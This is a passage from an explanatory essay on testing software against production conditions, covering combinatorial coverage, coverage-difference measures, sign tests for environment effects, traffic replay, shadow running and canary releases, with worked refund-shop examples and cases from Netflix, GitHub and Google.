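Pairwise tests could therefore have missed between 3% and 38% of these failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

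The evidence has some gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions needed to trigger the failure. Error reports include only failures that somebody noticed, and a fault that needs seven rare conditions could remain hidden for years. All the data are from 2010 or earlier, so they cannot show whether AI-written code follows the same pattern.

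In *Test them all, is it worth it* (2017), researchers built and tested all 26,256 configurations of a slightly restricted version of JHipster, so they did not depend on error reports. JHipster generates web applications from templates, without a language model, according to options the user selects. About 36% of the configurations failed, and six faults explained 99% of those failures. Five of the faults each required a combination of two options, and one required four. With the complete results, the researchers could calculate how many faults a smaller sample would have found.

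| Sample | Configurations | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own selection | 12 | 0 |
| All options on except one | 34 | 2.4 on average |
| All options off except one | 34 | 3.1 on average |
| Pairwise array | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| Three-way array | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 on average |

Changing one option at a time found at most about half of the faults. The pairwise array missed only the four-option fault, which the three-way array happened to include. Random samples did almost as well as the arrays because most faults affected many configurations. The rarest affected only 128 configurations, about 0.5% of the total. A random sample of 41 would include one of those only 18% of the time, while a pairwise array always includes one.

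Exhaustive testing took 4,376 hours of processor time, and building the system to do it took eight person-months. Few teams could test exhaustively for every release, but testing 126 configurations would often be feasible.

### Finding combinations that the tests lack

Covering arrays treat all valid combinations alike, whether or not production uses them. A team with production logs can instead list the combinations that occur in production and are missing from its tests. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure of this kind for comparing data sets, and Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, apply it to software testing as well. As *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it, with production and tests as the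 two data sets, the combinatorial coverage difference is

(t-way combinations in production but not in the tests) / (t-way combinations in production)

A result of 0 means that the tests include every combination found in production, and 1 means that they include none. Suppose that 1,000 refund requests contain these kinds:

| Format | Environment | Payment | Requests | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
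| Ordinary | Current | Card | 700 | Yes |
| Ordinary | Current | Voucher | 60 | Yes |
| Ordinary | Old | Card | 190 | Yes |
| Legacy | Current | Card | 40 | Yes |
| Legacy | Old | Voucher | 10 | No |

The tests include all six single values, so for t = 1 the difference is 0. For t = 2, production contains 12 pairs, and the tests lack three of them: legacy with old, legacy with voucher, and old with voucher. The difference is 3/12, or 25%. One new test, a legacy voucher refund in the old environment, would add all three.

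The 25% is a share of pairs, not requests. All three missing pairs occur only in the last row, which makes up 1% of traffic. But a single missing pair could instead account for a third of all requests, so the shop should list the number of requests beside each pair and start with pairs that are common or would do serious harm if they failed. The log also has to record which environment handled each request.

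Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker report that industrial tests miss many of the possible combinations of values, though they did not measure coverage of the combinations found in production. Tests written by engineers at Bombardier Transportation covered an average of 78.6% of pairs of values and 57% of combinations of three. The nearly 7,500 tests that NASA engineers wrote for a spacecraft's software also missed some pairs. Such gaps are worth closing. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites and found that coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of how many faults a suite detects.

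The same calculation can help locate a fault. If the earlier tests passed and the new one fails, the possible causes are the three pairs it added and the combination of all three values, because each single value has already appeared in a passing test. This reasoning works only if the software behaves the same way every time. If a value causes failure only half the time, an earlier pass doesn't rule it out.

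### Separating environment effects from random variation

A test that passes in one environment and fails in another may have failed by chance. In experiments with coding agents reported in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), one agent solved 6 of 10 tasks on the intended hardware but only 3 on a machine that imitated its speed. Another solved 14 of 24 tasks on the intended hardware and 17 on the imitation. Each agent had the same files on both machines, and Nguyen concludes that neither result shows an effect of the machine. AI agents ran and checked these experiments and wrote the paper, so a human replication would be useful.

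Repeated runs help show whether a particular input behaves differently in two environments. Suppose a request fails in 5 of 10 runs in the old environment and in none of 10 in the current one. If the environment made no difference, the chance that all five failures would fall in the old environment is 1.6%. A single run in each environment could not show a difference, because a request that fails half the time in both would still fail in the old environment and succeed in the current one 25% of the time.

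To compare environments more generally, testers should send the same inputs to each. Suppose that the shop sends 200 requests to both environments, and 30 fail in both, 12 only in the old one and 2 only in the current one. The totals are 42 and 32 failures. If these came from two unrelated sets of requests, a difference this large would occur by chance about 20% of the time. But the 30 shared failures say nothing about the environment. Without an environment effect, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split of 12 to 2 or more extreme in either direction has a probability of

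2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.3%

This is a sign test, which assumes that the requests are independent. Several requests from one customer may all fail for the same reason, in which case the shop should count customers instead of requests. Nguyen's analysis groups coding tasks by repository to handle the same problem.

The order of the runs matters too. If the shop tests the current environment in the morning and the old one during the evening peak, it cannot separate the effect of the environment from that of the load. Alternating between the two avoids this problem. Using several machines for each environment also keeps the shop from mistaking one faulty disk for a property of the environment. Programs may need time to settle after starting before their speed is measured, so the benchmark in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* runs each system for 90 seconds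 before measuring it. Each slowdown planted in the benchmark also had to be at least 20%, so that it would stand out from random variation.

The test system itself can cause failures that seem to come from the configuration being tested. In one round of the JHipster study, 2,325 configurations failed with the same network error, and the researchers reran them. Another 242 failures in the final results came from the testing tools and network, not from JHipster.

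Comparing many environments produces false alarms. If 20 environments have no effect and the shop tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each result needs a probability below 0.25%. The 1.3% above is over this limit, but it would be convincing if the shop had planned only that comparison.

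Another approach is to choose the most suspicious result and test it once on new inputs. Nguyen tested three changes to a coding agent this way. The changes were ahead by 1.0 to 6.2 percentage points in their first comparisons, but on new tasks the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none met the standard Nguyen had set in advance. In simulations, a change with no effect met that standard less than 2% of the time, but 32% to 41% of the time if the analyst first dropped the tasks with the worst results.

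These corrections apply to claims that an environment makes failures more common. A wrong refund is a fault even if it occurs only once in 20 environments, and the shop should investigate it without waiting for statistical significance.

### Spending a fixed number of runs

Using more runs to test rare combinations of inputs and environments leaves fewer for measuring the overall failure rate. A workable rule is to reserve a tenth of the runs for repeating suspicious results, give every combination that occurs in production a minimum number of runs, and choose the rest at random, in proportion to how often each combination occurs there.

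The minimum number of runs per cell depends on the failure rate the shop wants to detect. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that causes a fraction f of runs to fail, the shop needs about 3/f runs. Twenty runs are enough for a fault that affects 14% of requests in a cell, but a fault that affects 1% needs about 300. Cells where a failure would be very expensive should have a higher minimum.

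With 400 runs, the shop would set aside 40, use 80 for the four cells and draw the other 280 at random. Its chance of missing the fault in the old environment would be less than one in a million, compared with 13% if it drew all 400 at random. But the overall failure rate would be less certain. If no random draw failed, its upper limit would be about 1.1% from 280 draws, compared with 0.75% from 400.

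With four factors of three values each, a minimum of 20 runs in each of the 81 configurations would take 1,620 runs. Applying the minimum to only the nine rows of the pairwise array would take 180. The shop should use new requests each time and alternate between the two versions of the array, so the repeated runs also cover more combinations of three values. If 180 runs are still too many, it can lower the minimum to five per row, for a total of 45. This would still give it a 97% chance of finding a fault that makes half of the runs with a given pair fail.

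## Checking the match on live traffic

Production traffic involves formats, servers and settings that nobody thought to test, so many teams check a new version against real requests before releasing it to all customers. They can replay recorded requests, run the new version beside the old one while customers still get the old one's answers (shadow running), or let the new version serve a small share of customers (a canary release).

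| | Replay | Shadow running | Canary release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Recorded requests | Copies of requests as they arrive | Live requests from some customers |
| What the team compares | Old and new answers | Old and new answers, and speed | Failures, speed and customer behaviour in two groups |
| Whose answer the customer gets | The old version's | The old version's | The new version's, within the canary group |
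| What it tends to miss | Faults that depend on data that has since changed | Writes, payments and customers' reactions | Rare faults and faults that need full load |

### Replaying recorded traffic

In a replay, the team sends each recorded request to both the old and new versions and lists every difference between the answers. Shin, Shikhare and Emmanuel, in *Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely*, describe using this method on a rewritten server that supplies Netflix's mobile apps with data about titles. Their tool sampled production requests and compared the two servers' answers field by field. The new server left out an identifier in one answer and encoded the é in "Série" differently in another. The replay also tested the rules that decide which titles a customer can see. These rules depend on subscription and location and are hard to check by eye. When engineers wrote queries by hand,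 they forgot to include some fields.

Replay is harder when the response depends on stored data. Suppose the shop records a refund request on Monday and replays it on Wednesday against current data. Both versions report that the order has already been refunded, so their responses match even though neither version calculated a refund. To avoid this, the shop has to restore the database to its state just before the recording, give each version its own copy, and replay the requests in order. OpenSearch's *Replay captured traffic*, a guide to a tool that moves search data between systems, warns that starting a replay before the older data has loaded can put old data and live changes in the wrong order.

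Netflix replayed only idempotent requests, which give the same result however often they run, and excluded personal information. Writes can also be replayed in a separate environment. *Automatic Prevention of Accidents in Production* (Park, 2020) describes a system at Google that replays sampled requests, including some that change data. But the shop can't replay real payments, so it needs a mock payment provider, which may share the code's wrong assumptions. A recording also contains only customers' responses to the old version. If the new version shows no confirmation and customers click "refund" again, the recording won't include the second click.

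### Running the new version in the shadow of the old

Shadow running makes the same comparison while the request is live, so the data has little time to change. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) introduces a library for this purpose. For each chosen request, the library runs the old and new code in random order, records both answers and their timings, and returns the old code's answer to the user. If the new code crashes, the library records the error and the user notices nothing.

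GitHub used the library when replacing the code that merges two versions of a project's files. According to GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things*, the experiment started with 1% of requests, enough to expose obvious faults. Engineers then increased the share and spent four days correcting wrong answers and slow runs. The experiment ended with 24 hours at 100% of requests without a mismatch or a slow run, after comparing tens of millions of merges in total.

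In March 2026, the security company Reco described using AI to rewrite JSONata, a language for querying structured data, as a Go library. Willison (2026) notes that JSONata's existing tests helped produce a working version in seven hours, for $400 of model use. Reco then ran the new library in shadow mode in a pre-production system, fixed unusual cases as they appeared, and switched over after three consecutive days without a mismatch.

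*An Expensive Language Boundary*, an unsigned summary from agentlab-fun, reports that billions of events were processed before the switch. Even that many events provide little evidence about one that occurs only at the end of the month. Only the events since the last fix count towards a zero-failure bound, and many of them may have been near-copies of one another. The account is also the company's own, and it describes a port, for which the old program provides an unusually complete reference.

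Shadow running is dangerous for code that writes data. GitHub uses its library only for read operations. If both versions of the refund function ran in full, the customer would receive two refunds. The shop could separate calculating the amount from making the payment and shadow only the calculation. This would expose a forgotten discount but not a crash between the credit and the status change.

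Copied requests can also miss effects outside the program that receives them. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) explains that Netflix rejected shadow traffic for checking its catalogue data because copied requests to the catalogue service could not reproduce everything that happens before a film plays. Copied traffic can also distort speed comparisons. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software gradually, notes that if two systems share a cache (a store of recently used data), copied traffic makes the cache look more effective than it is.

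### Deciding which answer is wrong

When old and new answers differ, either may be wrong, or both may be acceptable. Most mismatches in GitHub's merge experiment occurred because the old code timed out while the new code finished. Others occurred because the two versions recorded slightly different timestamps for the same merge. GitHub removed those mismatches by giving both versions the same timestamp.

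The npm documentation for another version of the library suggests replacing timestamps and random identifiers with placeholders before the comparison. That is easier but can hide a real fault. If the shop replaces every date, it will not notice that the new version calculates the wrong return deadline.

Running the old version twice on each request shows how much its answers vary without any change in the code. Suppose the old version disagrees with itself on 300 of 10,000 requests. If the new version disagrees with it on 310, chance can easily explain the extra 10. If it disagrees on 420, the extra 120 is about four and a half standard deviations, so the shop should look for a fault. Fernandez-Ivern's *Stress Free Change Validation at Netflix* describes filters that reduce this noise to effectively zero. The shop would still need to plant a few faults to check that its filters don't also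 remove real differences.

The old version can also have bugs that nobody has noticed. In one of GitHub's mismatches, the new code reported a conflict and the old code reported a successful merge. The file had 768 conflicts, and the old program returned that number as its exit code. The shell that ran it keeps only the lowest eight bits of an exit code. Because 768 is three times 256, this left 0, which means success, and the merged file contained raw conflict markers. GitHub's engineers fixed the bug in Git, the underlying version-control program. They found two serious bugs of this sort in the old code, along with a missing step in the new code.

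A team may still want to keep some odd behaviour. GitHub warns that users come to rely on whatever a system does with faulty stored data. Shin and colleagues could not decide whether an empty list or a null value was more correct, and they could not easily check how the apps would handle a change, so they matched the old server where possible.

A new version can also match the old one and still be wrong for users. GitHub (2023) reports that the merge code that passed its comparison later caused a steady stream of support tickets, because it sometimes failed to merge files that users could merge on their own machines. GitHub had compared the code with its own older code, not with what users ran. It has since moved to the method that Git now uses by default, and for part of that move it ran a shadow experiment more than 730,000 times, on 0.5% of users.

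For the shop, it makes sense to group differences by pattern first, since one cause may produce thousands of them. Someone who knows the refund policy can then judge a few from each group. If a difference is intended, the rule for ignoring it should be narrow. Ignoring "one cent lower on discounted orders" is safer than ignoring every difference on discounted orders, which would also hide a refund 10 euros too high.

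### Canary release and its arithmetic

In a canary release, some customers receive the new version, and the team compares their results with those of a control group that still uses the old one. Google gives the example of a release that fails on 20% of requests. If the canary receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is only 1%, which staff might not notice, so they have to measure the two groups separately.

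The chance of finding a fault depends on how many requests the canary receives. If a fault affects 1 request in 1,000, the chance that 5,000 requests all succeed is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the canary:

| Canary requests | Time needed | Chance that no request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 37% |
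| 5,000 | 50 hours | 0.7% |

A team that releases daily can't wait 50 hours for each canary. Sending 5% of traffic to the canary would reduce the wait to 10 hours but expose customers to the fault five times as fast.

Some requests fail under any version, so a failure does not always show that the release is faulty. Suppose 1 refund request in 1,000 fails because the customer's card has expired, and a faulty release makes another 1 in 1,000 fail. In 5,000 requests, the shop would expect 5 failures from a sound release and 10 from the faulty one. If it stops every release with 10 or more failures, it catches the faulty release only 54% of the time and stops about 3% of sound ones. With 50,000 requests and a threshold of 70 failures, it would catch the faulty release almost every time and stop fewer than 1% of sound ones.

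The canary also has to receive the kind of requests that trigger the fault. The 1-in-1,000 fault could be the one described earlier, which affects 2% of legacy requests. A random sample of 5,000 requests would include about 250 legacy requests, but a canary limited to the shop's own staff might include none. The monitoring then has to detect the failure. A function that ignores discounts reports success even when it pays 50 instead of 40, and an overpaid customer may not complain.

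Faults that depend on total load can stay hidden in a small canary. Suppose the new version sends the database ten queries per refund instead of one, and the database handles no other queries. The number of queries rises by only 9% when the new version has 1% of traffic, but tenfold when it has all of it. A database with room for 50% more queries would become overloaded once the new version had about 5.6% of traffic. The shop could find this fault by increasing the share in stages and waiting for a daily peak at each stage. It could also count queries per refund, which would reveal the tenfold increase even at 1%.

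Gradual release does not help if a fault is triggered only after the release, as Microsoft's outage showed. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on a similar outage in June 2025. Google had added a policy check to its cloud service on 29 May and released it region by region, but the faulty code would run only after a particular policy change, which came on 12 June. Google's engineers could have made a harmless version of that change in the first region before releasing the check to the next.

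*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes canary releases at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders. In the third quarter of 2025, its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases. The post does not separate AI-written releases from the rest, so the figure is evidence that canaries catch many faults, but not that AI caused them. The company expects AI to write more of its code. It reports no decline in code quality so far, which it credits to careful human inspection.

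Some faults passed CloudKitchens' early checks. When a developer accidentally deleted a function that other programs called, the canary produced no measurements of it to compare. Some changes to a data format even made the canary look healthier than the control group, because only the new version could read the new format. The company now also tracks important operations from beginning to end.

Of these methods, only canary releases can show how customers react. In Netflix's "sticky" canaries, each customer stays on one version throughout the experiment, so engineers can see whether the new version changes how often people press play. Shin and colleagues used sticky canaries for requests that replay could not handle. But a customer assigned to a faulty version keeps encountering the fault until the experiment ends.

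### Monitoring after release

Production can change after a release has passed every check, even if nobody touches the code. Amados describes an incident at Netflix in which a manual repair emptied part of a data feed, and customers could not play some titles. The company's canaries for new code did not catch the problem because the code had not changed. Netflix now tests each new version of the catalogue on live traffic and compares how often customers start playback. In trials with deliberately corrupted data, which used about 0.2% of global traffic, the system detected the problem in 2.5 to 4 minutes.

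Deciding whether to block a batch of data is harder when the defects are smaller. In *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that almost every new batch of data for retraining machine-learning models had some corrupted values, and that blocking too many batches left the models out of date.

To detect new kinds of input, the shop can count the requests each day that match no kind in its test set. If these normally make up 0.35% of 10,000 daily requests, it would expect about 35, give or take 12. A day with 80 would need investigation, although one customer's faulty program could be responsible for most of them. The shop can also compare the whole distribution of requests with that of the tests to find broader shifts. To detect changes in the environment, it can run its recording script every night and compare the result with the record from the last test.

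Each production failure should also become a test. The shop needs to save the request, the relevant stored data and the environment, and replace personal details without removing whatever triggered the failure. The expected answer should again come from the refund policy. The new test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code.

These tests should stay separate from the random sample the shop uses to estimate its failure rate, since they over-represent cases that have already failed. If an AI agent uses the failed request to write the fix, the shop should also keep some similar requests hidden from the agent.

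If only the shares of known kinds of requests have changed, the shop can reweight its existing sample. It should draw a new random sample when new kinds appear, when requests within a kind have changed, or when the code's author has seen the old sample. If the environment changes, the shop needs to rerun the tests, but it may be able to reuse the same requests.

### How far to rely on live checks

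The argument for relying mainly on live checks is that production supplies the right inputs, environments and frequencies, so no one has to guess them. GitHub calls behaviour on production data "the only true test" of whether a rewritten system matches the old one. Dauginis and Chen add that companies will want lighter safeguards if AI keeps writing more code.

Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation company Waze expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. A team still needs other checks for the rest.

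The main objection is that failures harm customers. Dauginis and Chen calculate that, at 1,000 orders a minute, a bad release to 5% of traffic could affect 150 customers even if the company withdrew it within three minutes. The harm also grows with the number of releases. Suppose the shop makes 500 changes a month, 2% of them have a fault that breaks 1 request in 1,000, and each canary receives 5,000 requests. About 50 refunds would then fail every month during canaries alone. If AI raised the number of changes to 2,000 a month and the share of faulty ones stayed the same, about 200 refunds would fail.

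Replay and shadow running could find many of these faults without giving any customer a wrong answer, so a canary is hard to justify as the first check on a refund calculation. A canary is easier to justify for faults that depend on real payments or customers' reactions, which the other methods can't reproduce.

It also matters whether the shop can undo the damage. Returning to the old version stops new failures but doesn't recover money already paid or data already leaked. The shop could hold the canary's payments for an hour so that staff can cancel wrong ones. Customers would wait longer for their refunds, and some might request them again, so the shop would first have to test that a second request doesn't produce a second payment.
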